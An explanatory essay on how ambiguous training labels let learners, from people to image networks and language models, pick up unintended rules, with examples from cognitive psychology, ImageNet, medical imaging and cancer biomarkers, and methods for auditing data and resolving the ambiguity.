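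A teacher can show a learner either a Dalmatian or a poodle to teach a new word, which the learner thinks is equally likely to mean "dog" or "Dalmatian". If the teacher chose at random between the animals that fit the word, seeing a Dalmatian would make "Dalmatian" twice as likely as "dog". That would leave "dog" with a probability of 1 in 3, whereas a poodle would make it certain. If a teacher who means "dog" chooses each animal in proportion to the probability the learner would then give to "dog", she shows the poodle three times out of four. A learner who knows this will conclude from a Dalmatian that "Dalmatian" is four times as likely as "dog". When the teacher takes that into account, the ratio rises to six, and each further round of such reasoning adds two. With enough rounds, a single Dalmatian makes the learner almost certain that the word means "Dalmatian".

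Shafto and Goodman tested the model in 2008 with a hidden rectangle on a board. Teachers tended to mark two points inside the rectangle at opposite corners, and learners who knew that a teacher had chosen the points guessed a rectangle that fitted closely around them. The teaching dimension, which Goldman and Kearns calculated for such classes of rules, does not account for what learners infer from knowing that a teacher chose the examples, because it requires the examples to work for every learner whose guesses are consistent with them.

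Trusting a teacher can make a learner miss things. Elizabeth Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschool children a toy with several hidden functions. An experimenter told some children that she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. Other children saw her make it squeak apparently by accident. The children who were taught explored the toy less and found fewer of its other functions, presumably because they assumed a helpful teacher would have shown them anything else it did.

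### Two, four, six

Trust in the examples may also explain a well-known failure. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason asked 29 students to find a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers, a task that researchers later adapted for language models. He told them that 2, 4, 6 followed the rule and asked them to announce a rule only when they felt confident. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", and only six students got it right on their first announcement. Many had guessed something like "even numbers that go up by two", proposed more sets that fitted this guess, and were told each time that the set followed the rule.

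Guessing "even numbers that go up by two" was reasonable on the assumption that Wason had chosen his example as a teacher would, but he deliberately chose a misleading one. Among whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are 48 sets of three that fit this rule and 161,700 sets of three increasing numbers. The size principle therefore favours the narrower rule by about 3,400 to 1 after the example 2, 4, 6. Someone who wanted to teach the broader rule would have given an example like 3, 17, 42.

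Proposing only sets that fit one's guess can be a reasonable strategy in general, though it is harder to defend in this task. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that it exposes a guess that is too broad, because some of the proposals will get a "no", but can't expose a guess that lies wholly inside the true rule. People do better when they have two rules to find. When Ryan Tweney and colleagues (1980) called the sets that followed the rule "DAX" and all the others "MED", and asked people to discover both rules, more than half got the answer at the first attempt. Looking for what makes a set "MED" gives people a reason to try sets that don't fit their guess about "DAX".

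### The same ambiguous tasks for people and language models

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and language models the same problems, in which they had to put an X or a Y after a short sentence such as "The researcher is in the museum". The correct letter depended on one of two features of the sentence, for instance whether its subject was human or whether the place was indoors. The study used six features, grouped into three pairs. The researchers left out punctuation and capital letters as features because those might be much easier for people to represent than for models.

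In the first experiment, people and models received an instruction and two labelled examples that fitted both features. When the instruction named the feature, people were always right in five of the six tasks. Two GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did almost as well, and the other models did fairly badly.

When the instruction did not name the feature, nothing in the problem showed which of the two was correct, and people were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. The exception was the task that depended on whether the sentence contained "not", where people were right every time. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people. If so, the same preference would have misled them whenever the intended feature was the other one in the pair, which was whether the sentence named someone.

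In the second experiment, people and models labelled 20 sentences without an instruction and saw the correct answer after each one. If two features vary independently, the chance that both still fit all the answers after five sentences is 1 in 16, so a perfect learner would soon stop making mistakes. Neither people nor models came close to this. Text-davinci-002 clearly did better than the people, who scored about as well as two plain language models that lacked its additional training.

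The result shows that people's advantage with a few examples isn't universal. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the result superhuman, because the participants were one group of paid online workers who may have become tired or distracted. The problems also lacked most of what helps people elsewhere. Nobody had chosen the sentences to be helpful, and, apart from negation, no feature was much more natural than its rival.

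Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned a plain model, davinci, on 272 ambiguous examples from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two, where it caught up with text-davinci-002. Fine-tuning on similar examples in which only one feature varied did not improve its performance. The ambiguous examples seem to have taught the model to treat both features as possible until something distinguished them. Training can therefore teach a model this general behavior as well as particular preferences.

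### Cats with elephant skin

Photographs are a natural place to look for differences between people and networks because they usually show shape and texture together. A picture of a cat, for example, shows both its outline and its fur. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, notes that a network could in principle do well on ImageNet by texture alone. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are image networks that build up their answer from small patches.) ImageNet's labels are therefore ambiguous training data, because a cat's shape and its fur both predict the label "cat".

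Geirhos and colleagues separated the two cues by making pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people's answers matched one of the two cues, they matched the shape about 96 per cent of the time. For a standard network called ResNet-50, the figure was about 22 per cent. The researchers then trained the same network on a version of ImageNet in which they had replaced the textures with those of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The figure rose to about 81 per cent, which shows that the network could learn to use shape but had relied on texture when texture was enough to predict the label.

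However, a network that classifies objects by shape may not use the whole shape as people do. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* concludes that these networks pick up short pieces of outline and how neighbouring pieces relate, but not how all the parts of an object fit together.

More recent comparisons still show a gap between people and networks. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five of the best networks named the shape of a mismatched picture in 35 per cent of trials and the texture in 27 per cent. People named the shape correctly in 87 per cent and the texture in 56 per cent. The experimenters told people which of the two to name, while the networks gave a single set of probabilities. But people's score for shape alone was higher than the networks' scores for shape and texture combined,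 so the instructions can't account for the whole difference.

### Silhouettes and crosses

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a study in the journal *iScience* comparing more than 200 image networks with people. According to the German news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, without an outline. In others, many small copies of an object filled the picture in rows, which kept the details but destroyed the overall outline.

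None of the networks reproduced how people's success varied across all these conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Networks trained on pictures paired with text were closer to people overall, but they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested it in isolation.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animal or object easily. Most of the networks failed, labeling the outline of a cat or butterfly as a crossword puzzle, a window grille or chain mail.

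These two results are evidence of different faults. A picture of a cat made of crosses is also a picture of crosses, so "crossword puzzle" is a poor answer mainly because the experimenters were asking about the outline. A solid black silhouette has no texture to compete with its shape, so a network that can't name it is missing an ability rather than just relying on another cue.

Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the networks' training or design. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, blames the design of convolutional networks and argues that more data won't fix it. But changes in training have made a large difference. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on images that start blurred and faint and gradually sharpen, imitating how children's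 sight develops. Their preference for shape more than doubled and reached roughly the human level, which the researchers put at 88 per cent or more, the average for children aged four to six. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, trained networks on sequences of views of the same scene and information about how the viewer was moving. These networks matched people's accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. Neither result shows that a network sees silhouettes as people do, but both make it unlikely that the design alone is to blame.

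### Better assumptions or shared ones

People may learn well from a few examples because their assumptions are better than those of networks, or because they share the assumptions of the people who teach and test them. There is a good case that people's assumption about shape is better. An outline often remains visible in fog or at dusk, when surface detail has gone, so a self-driving car that could recognise a pedestrian's silhouette would be safer regardless of what people took the word "pedestrian" to mean.

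Other evidence favours shared assumptions. For instance, people's preferences for some features over others can make them less accurate. In experiments with specially designed pictures, people often ignored clearly visible features that predicted the label very well, while networks trained on the same pictures learned to use them. The networks would have been the better learners if those labels had been the intended concept.

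Monkeys have eyes like ours but no language, which makes them a useful comparison with people. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* summarises experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which monkeys learned to sort photographs into two groups and then had to sort new ones. They learned to tell indoor from outdoor scenes and large objects from small ones, and they applied these rules to new photographs. When the experimenters had divided the photographs at random, the monkeys learned slowly and generalised poorly, as people do. They also failed to generalise the difference between objects from Eastern and Western cultures, which people generalise well. Across all the tasks, the monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, whereas people behaved more like networks trained to match images with language. Some of the assumptions people use when learning therefore seem to come from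 primate vision, and others from language.

Models don't learn all of these assumptions from photographs. Swissinfo's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* quotes him as saying that current models are not fully like people, even though they were trained on an enormous number of photographs taken by people. More direct information about people's judgments can help. The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable* describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and German institutions adjusted networks to match how people judge what they see. The adjusted networks generalised better and made fewer errors. Both explanations predict this, because people also wrote most of the labels that count as correct in such tests.

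A better test is to predict something whose right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared statistical formulas with trained people, such as doctors and psychologists, at predicting the same outcomes. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They usually drew on records of many cases, so the studies don't compare people and programs learning from the same few examples. But the studies do suggest that being good at working out what a teacher means by a word like "fep" gives people no general advantage in predicting which patients will recover.

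## What is observed in real datasets and systems in use

Experimenters build ambiguous training data on purpose, but the makers of most real datasets collect the photographs or patient records they can get and label each one. Someone then has to investigate the dataset to find out which rules the labels fit besides the intended one.

### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's makers took category names from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, and searched the web for pictures of each category. They then paid online workers to check the results. A worker checking the results for "electric guitar" had to say whether each picture contained one. Nobody asked the workers what else was in the picture or what it mainly showed. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories and gives each picture only one label. A photograph of a guitarist performing could be labeled "electric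 guitar", "microphone" or "stage", depending on which search found it, and any of these labels could be correct.

In 2020, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues asked people to look again at 10,000 of the pictures. More than a fifth contained objects from several categories. Networks scored over 10 percentage points lower on these pictures than on those with a single object, but the gap largely disappeared when the researchers accepted the name of any object in the picture. Under the usual marking, a network would have to predict which object somebody had searched for to score higher, and that has little to do with recognising the objects themselves.

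Some labels in widely used datasets are wrong. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used a program to flag pictures whose labels conflicted with a trained network's confident predictions, then had people check them. They estimated that at least 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet's standard test set were wrong, and 3.3 per cent on average across ten widely used test sets. Their count includes some pictures for which people accepted both the given label and another one, so it doesn't fully separate wrong labels from correct but incomplete ones.

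Wrong labels and ambiguous labels need different remedies. If a picture of a cello is labeled "violin", a second person can correct it, and a model can still learn the right labels despite scattered mistakes like this if it has enough correct examples. The label "stage" on the picture of the guitarist is already correct, but the model needs a picture of an empty stage, or of a guitar in a bedroom, to determine which part of the scene the label refers to.

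The way people collect labels can also make networks look worse than they are. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and networks' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They had matched the new pictures to the old ones by the share of workers who accepted each label, but with only about ten workers per picture, some doubtful pictures got a high share by luck. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) corrected for this and calculated that only about 3.6 points of an average 11.7-point fall remained.

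### When the people who label disagree

Dataset makers often have several people label each example, then keep the majority's answer. This works well if the minority is mistaken. In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement comes from such mistakes, using about 500 pairs of sentences. They asked 50 people per pair to rate on a scale how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. For about a fifth of the pairs, the ratings clustered around more than one point, and the disagreement persisted when the researchers collected more ratings or gave people more context.

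Suppose the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the second is "A man is performing for an audience". Annotators who ask what is usually true will say the second follows from the first, while those who ask what must be true will say it doesn't. If the first group is in the majority for some pairs and the second group for others, the final labels won't consistently follow either concept, and a model that fits them all will have learned a mixture that no annotator intended.

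Different methods can give the same tumour different labels. Some tumours have microsatellite instability (MSI), in which short repeated stretches of DNA have changed in length because the cells can't repair copying errors. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* notes that an MSI label may come from staining the tissue for repair proteins, measuring the DNA directly, sequencing, or a doctor's report. In one study by Nowak and colleagues, a model agreed less with one of the tests, which may have reflected a real biological difference between the tests rather than a fault in the model. Models trained on different datasets with a column headed "MSI" can therefore learn slightly different concepts.

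### Health costs in place of health needs

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to estimate how much care each patient needed, but its makers trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, because insurance records contain costs but no measure of need. A label used in place of the intended one is called a proxy label.

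One program used to select patients for extra care scored them by their predicted healthcare costs. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be more ill to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for extra care, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this difference would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

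The program had learned exactly what its labels measured, so it had not taken a shortcut. Checking the bills would not have exposed the problem, and more records would only have made the program better at predicting bills. The researchers could detect the problem because they also had diagnoses and test results, which gave them a separate measure of health. When they trained one model on total costs and another on the number of active chronic conditions, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the first model's highest-risk group and 26.7 per cent of the second's. The number of conditions is also a proxy for health, because doctors can record an illness only in patients who come to see them.

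| What the label does | Example | Do more examples of the same kind help? | What would expose the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| names the wrong thing | a cello labelled "violin" | yes, if the mistakes are random | a second look at the picture |
| fits several concepts | a guitarist on stage labelled "stage" | no | a picture of an empty stage |
| measures a different concept | cost in place of need | no | a separate measure of need |

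### Hospitals, chest drains and scanners

Researchers found several early examples of shortcuts in models that read chest X-rays. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent from the other. A network could identify which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, partly by using a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image.

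Medical researchers often report a model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.86. Their network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

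In 2020 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested their network for detecting collapsed lungs. Most of the X-rays labeled as collapsed lungs showed patients who already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The network's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, the patients a new diagnosis would help. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected COVID-19 from X-rays. Developers had often taken the positive and negative X-rays from different sources. The AUC fell from 0.995 on X-rays from the original sources to about 0.70 on X-rays from elsewhere.

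Balancing the hospitals may not be enough, because individual machines leave traces too. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of photoacoustic imaging, which uses light and ultrasound to show blood vessels. Networks identified with 100 per cent accuracy which of four scanners had made an image, even when the scanners were the same model. When the researchers arranged the data so that the scanner was correlated with artery disease, the networks used the scanner to predict the disease. Because the researchers created part of this correlation themselves, the study shows that real machines leave a usable trace, but not how often developers have trained a diagnostic model on data in which the trace mattered.

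### Predicting mutations from tissue slides

Doctors test tumours for biomarkers, which are mutations and other molecular features that help them choose a patient's treatment. Hospitals already make stained tissue slides of most tumours, so a network that could read biomarkers from the slides would save time and money. In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined whether such networks detect the biomarkers themselves.

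The team analysed slides from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). It compared leading types of model with an ideal one that would respond only to a biomarker's own effects on the tissue. Isolating those effects is difficult because many biomarkers tend to occur together, while others rarely do. A mutation in the gene BRAF, for example, often occurs in tumours that also have MSI. A network may learn to recognise the combination and report it as a BRAF mutation, as the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* explains.

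To detect this, the researchers held the correlated feature fixed, for instance by testing the models only on tumours with MSI or only on high-grade breast cancers (grade describes how abnormal a tumour's cells look under a microscope). Accuracy fell substantially in these subgroups. Models that predicted MSI in colorectal cancer also did worse when the researchers grouped the tumours by other linked biomarkers. Accuracy fell similarly when they grouped patients by grade or by total number of mutations.

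An invented example with 1,000 tumours shows how testing within subgroups exposes a shortcut.

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 100 | 100 |
| No MSI | 40 | 760 |

Suppose a model recognises MSI perfectly, knows nothing about BRAF, and predicts a BRAF mutation whenever it sees MSI. It is right about 860 of the 1,000 tumours. There are 140 × 860 = 120,400 ways to pair a tumour that has the mutation with one that doesn't. The model ranks the right one higher in 100 × 760 = 76,000 pairs and gives both the same score in 100 × 100 + 40 × 760 = 40,400. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is

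(76,000 + 20,200) / 120,400 ≈ 0.80

The model gives every tumour in the MSI group the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 in that group. Its AUC is also 0.5 in the other group. A fairly high overall AUC can therefore come entirely from the correlated feature.

Even within a subgroup, accuracy alone can hide a model's failure to detect a mutation. The model predicts "no mutation" for all 800 tumours without MSI, so it is right for 95 per cent of them but misses all 40 that have the mutation.

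The accuracy of the Warwick team's models did not generally fall to the level of guessing, as far as the published summaries indicate, so the shortcut may not explain all of it. Accuracy may also fall within a subgroup because its tumours are more alike and so harder to tell apart, and results from small subgroups are less certain. Still, a large fall across several cancers and several ways of grouping the patients is good evidence that correlated features contributed substantially to the models' accuracy.

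The researchers also compared the networks with predictions based only on the tumour's grade, which pathologists already record. In certain prediction tasks, the networks were just over 80 per cent accurate, while predictions from grade alone were about 75 per cent accurate. The networks therefore added little to what doctors already had for those tasks. The comparison doesn't prove that the networks were relying on grade, since two methods can get similar scores in different ways.

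*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies published up to March 2026, concludes that the studies support the idea that routine slides contain molecular information a model can extract. This is compatible with a network predicting BRAF by recognising MSI, because the network has still extracted real molecular information from the slide, though about a different biomarker from the one in its label. High overall accuracy in many studies can't show how much of the extracted information concerns the intended biomarker.

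### When a correlated cue is good enough

Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author of the study, compares predicting BRAF from MSI with predicting rain from umbrellas. Such a model might still be useful, just as umbrellas are a good guide to whether you need a coat. In the invented example, a hospital that could afford only 200 genetic tests would find 100 of the 140 BRAF mutations by testing the tumours the model picked out, compared with about 28 by testing tumours at random.

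The other 40 patients have the mutation without MSI, and the model would miss them all. This is acceptable if the hospital uses the model to decide whom to test first and tests the rest later, but not if it uses the model's answer instead of the test to decide who gets a drug. Dawood and colleagues similarly see a use for current models in research and in sorting cases, but they want doctors to confirm biomarkers with molecular tests before choosing a treatment.

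The correlation also has to hold at every hospital that uses the model. If BRAF mutations occur without MSI more often in another hospital's patients, the model will miss a larger share of the mutations there. A network that recognised the mutation's own effects on tissue would avoid this problem, though it could still fail at the new hospital for other reasons, such as different stains or scanners.

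### Two networks and 250 diffraction patterns

Materials scientists at Case Western Reserve University compared two networks that estimated how much of a titanium alloy was in each of two crystal forms, alpha and beta. The networks had the same examples for their final training and reached similar accuracy by different means. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes the work, which Redad Mehdi led and *Communications Materials* published in 2026.

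X-rays reflect strongly from a crystal only at certain angles. According to Bragg's law, the main reflection from layers of atoms a distance d apart occurs at the angle θ for which

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength of the X-rays. The atoms in alpha and beta crystals have different spacings, so each form produces bright reflections at its own set of angles. A physicist would estimate the proportions of the two forms by comparing how bright these reflections are.

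Mehdi and colleagues pretrained two networks on ImageNet photographs, then trained one of them further on simulated diffraction patterns. They fine-tuned both on the same 250 patterns from real experiments. Both were highly accurate in ordinary tests. However, robustness tests and attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer, showed that the network trained without simulations relied on background texture and pixel noise, whereas the other relied mainly on the Bragg reflections.

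Some kinds of saliency map are unreliable. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that scrambling a network's weights barely changes the maps that certain methods produce. Here the robustness tests agree with the maps, which makes the result more convincing than the maps alone would.

One possible reason that noise could predict an alloy's composition is that scientists often measure similar samples together, so patterns from the same session share both a composition and the quirks of the equipment that day. The second network probably didn't rely on the noise because it had already learned from simulations to respond to reflections.

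### Auditing the data before training

The X-ray, cancer and alloy studies show that shortcuts occur in data that nobody designed to contain them, but they can't show how common shortcuts are. Researchers usually investigate a dataset because they suspect a problem, and a striking failure is easier to publish than a check that found nothing. Companies also rarely publish the faults they find in their own products. Nobody knows how many models have been checked for shortcuts, so there is no sensible way to calculate an overall rate.

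A more systematic approach is to check every recorded property of a dataset, including those that nobody suspects. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, G-AUDIT, that does this before anyone trains the model. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier version, checked against hundreds of trained models, reliably found artificial marks that were almost invisible to people.

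For each property, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, G-AUDIT asks two things. The first is how much the property reveals about the label, which the researchers call its utility. If Y is the label and A is the property, they start from

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is, and H(Y | A) how uncertain it remains once A is known. They then adjust the result for agreement that would arise by chance. If half the examples have each label, a two-valued property that matches the label 90 per cent of the time has a value of about 0.53 bits. One that matches it 63 per cent of the time has a value of about 0.05.

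A property with high utility is a danger only if the model can detect it. The researchers therefore train a separate network to predict the property from the image, text or table, and measure how much its predictions reveal about the true value. They call this measure the property's detectability.

The separate network might infer the property indirectly, by recognising the disease. For example, if a clinic had photographed more cancers in 2018 than in other years, a network could guess "2018" whenever it recognised a cancer. Where the disease affects the image, the researchers prevent this by training a separate network for each label, using only examples with that label.

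They can't do the same when the recorded facts help cause the outcome, as when a model predicts deaths in intensive care. Suppose that serious wounds and a certain disease both kill patients but are otherwise unrelated. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had the disease. Looking only at the deaths would therefore make wounds and disease appear connected, and the audit would overstate how detectable each was. In such cases, G-AUDIT trains on all patients together.

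Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, leaving out any with missing information. Each lesion was labeled malignant or benign.

| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
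| sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size and year of collection ranked as the most likely shortcuts, well ahead of the personal characteristics that bias audits usually examine. Image size probably indicates which camera or clinic produced the photograph. The researchers had first resized all the photographs to the same dimensions, but a network could still predict the original size.

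To test whether a utility as small as 0.05 could matter, the researchers added an easily visible artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it matched the label, and trained a model on each version. They then tested the models on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong answer. With a mark about as useful as image size, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than when the mark kept its usual relation to the label. This is a worst case, because it would be very unusual for a hospital's cameras to indicate the wrong answer for every patient.

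The method also works on other kinds of data. In one test, a model had to judge whether a doctor's wording was stigmatising in 5,201 short passages from medical records. For example, the word "claims" may cast doubt on the patient in "the patient claims to brush twice a day", but not in "insurance claims". In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. A model that used specialty as a shortcut could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in these records were women and about 95 per cent of the paediatric patients were Black.

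In the records of 34,386 intensive care patients, many of the most easily detected properties were missing measurements. The table marked a missing temperature with a negative number, so a model could easily detect that nobody had recorded one. Whether a test was done can depend on a hospital's routines, and a model might use this to predict deaths without learning much about the patient's condition.

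G-AUDIT can check only properties that somebody has recorded. An audit of the photographs in the tank story would have flagged sunshine only if the army had recorded the weather. Because the method checks one property at a time, it could also miss properties that predict the label only in combination. If the label were "yes" for "tank or snow, but not both", and tanks and snow each appeared independently in half the photographs, neither alone would help predict the label. Drenkow and colleagues assume that such cases do not occur.

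A high score on both measures doesn't prove that a property is a shortcut either, since a real sign of disease would also score highly. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave the final judgement to people who know the subject. A dermatologist may want a model to use a patient's age, because skin cancer is more common in older people, but she is unlikely to want it to use the height of the image file.

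## Experiments that give the learner more than examples

An audit can reveal that the height of an image file predicts skin cancer in a collection of photographs, but nothing in the labels prevents a model from using it. The dermatologist has to add something, such as photographs from other clinics or information about what matters in the ones she has. These additions differ in how many rival rules they eliminate and how much work they take.

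### More varied examples

The smallest addition is more variety in the examples. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) measured its effect on small language models trained on artificial text. Each sequence of 50 symbols combined a "fact", a pair of symbols that always went together, as "France" and "Paris" might, with one of ten kinds of background pattern, called templates. They varied how many templates each of the 100 facts appeared in, from one to nine.

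If a model sees Paris paired with France in only one template, the examples fit both the rule that Paris goes with France in general and the rule that it does so only in texts of that kind. To find out which rule a model had learned, the researchers tested it on facts in templates where it had never seen them.

All the models eventually recalled the facts in familiar templates, though generally more slowly when each fact had appeared in many templates. Recall in unfamiliar templates depended on how the templates differed. In some arrangements, models that had seen each fact in very few templates never learned to recall it in new ones, however long they trained. More variety helped, but only after longer training, and an intermediate amount was best when training time was short.

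The models trained on text with little variety could have represented the right rule, but training didn't lead them to it. Behnia and colleagues showed this by reusing part of a model trained on varied text, the layers that turn symbols into numbers and back again. They put these layers into a new model and trained the rest of it on the text with little variety. The new model learned a solution that worked in unfamiliar templates.

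Varied examples rule out a rival rule only if they vary in the feature that rule uses. A model trained on photographs of fifty kinds of tank, all taken in sunshine, could still be using the sunshine to identify tanks. Adding variety therefore takes extra training, and the experimenter has to know, or guess, what the rival rules are.

### Keeping several answers open

A developer who doesn't know the rival rules can try to find them through training. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train one network with two or more outputs, called heads, and push the heads towards different rules. Training several networks in the usual way may not help, because they can all learn the same cue, as Shah and colleagues' networks did.

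Their illustration is a set of pictures with cows on grass and camels on sand. Every head has to get these labelled pictures right. The network also receives unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use it, including some cows on sand, and training makes the heads' answers to these as independent as possible. Leaving out a smaller term that stops a head from giving every picture the same answer, training minimises

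errors on labelled pictures + λ × mutual information between the heads' answers on unlabelled pictures

λ sets the strength of the second part. Mutual information, which G-AUDIT also starts from, measures here how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. Suppose half the unlabelled photographs in the tank case show a tank and, independently, half show sun. A "tank" head and a "sun" head then share 0 bits, while two "tank" heads share 1 bit. Two heads that always contradict each other also share 1 bit, because each answer reveals the other. The method therefore doesn't simply reward disagreement, which could produce two heads that rely on the same cue in opposite ways.

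This stage doesn't determine which head is right, so a person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head with the most correct answers. One labeled picture, such as a cow on sand, may be enough to choose between them.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a version of the Waterbirds images in which the background matched the bird in every training picture. The chosen head was right 82.4 per cent of the time on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 36.0 per cent when they chose between two independently trained networks in the same way. The method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two ways of retraining a network did with 128 labels.

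A person can sometimes choose between the heads without new labels. The researchers used images that paired a digit with a photograph and mapped the regions each head relied on. One head used the digit and the other used the photograph, so a person who knew that the photograph was the intended concept could pick the right head from the maps for one training picture.

The method needs unlabelled pictures in which one cue appears without the other. Without pictures of tanks under cloud or empty woods in sunshine, a "tank" head and a "sun" head will give the same answers on every picture. Each step of training also takes about twice as much computing. The results were mixed too. On a collection of celebrity faces, the method scored 55.0 per cent on the worst group, while a rival scored 81.1 per cent when the researchers used group labels to tune its settings and 40.6 per cent when they didn't.

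### Asking which concept the user meant

Arbital's entry on inductive ambiguity proposes something similar for the tank photographs. A person who looked at them might notice that the labels fit tanks, sunny days and bright pictures. She could then ask which the user meant, in words or by making new pictures that would distinguish the three possibilities.

A system that asked only about the exact boundary of brightness would never ask about tanks, so the entry suggests ways to look for a second concept. The system could check whether the positive examples have something in common that its current concept leaves out. It could also block the concept it has learned and see whether it can learn a different one from the same labels.

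Paul Christiano replied in a comment that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could already infer what was going on, for example by predicting what a person would say about two proposed classifications of a new picture. He concluded that the difficulty was motivation, not inference. He would build systems that respect people's preferences about when to ask.

I think this is true of a capable language model but not of a small image network, which may have learned nothing about tanks that it could ask about. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* gives an example with a capable language model. The researchers wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, so they trained it on conversations in which an assistant did so. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?"

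Gemini could presumably tell that this question was clear, but its training conversations fitted both "ask when the question is unclear" and "always ask", so they were ambiguous about when it should ask. Google DeepMind then had a language model scan batches of training conversations for patterns that recurred too often. Unlike G-AUDIT, this method can find patterns that nobody recorded beforehand. However, removing a pattern from the data only partly removes the habit. When the researchers removed conversations in which the assistant opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise, the model's use of such openings fell only from 52 to 41 per cent.

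A good question can eliminate a whole family of rules at once, such as every rule based on the weather. But answering it takes the user time, and the question helps only if she knows the answer.

### Marking what matters in each example

People can also say in advance which parts of an example should count. In 2017, Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez let people mark the parts of an input that a model should ignore. Training then minimises

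prediction error + λ × the sum, over all parts d, of (A_d × g_d)²

where A_d is 1 if someone has marked part d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and g_d is how much the model's output changes when part d changes.

Suppose a program gives each photograph a score of a × tank + b × sun, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score should be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In the army's photographs the two features always match, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit every label. Marking sun as irrelevant adds a penalty of λb², which is zero only when b is 0. The only rule that fits the labels without a penalty is then a = 1 and b = 0, which scores each photograph by whether it contains a tank.

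Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network got only a little over half of the test digits right. When the patches were marked, it did nearly as well as on digits without patches. Another version, for cases where nobody knows what to mark, trains a series of networks and penalises each for using the parts of the image that earlier ones relied on. A person then chooses among the networks. This is close to Arbital's suggestion of blocking one concept to look for another.

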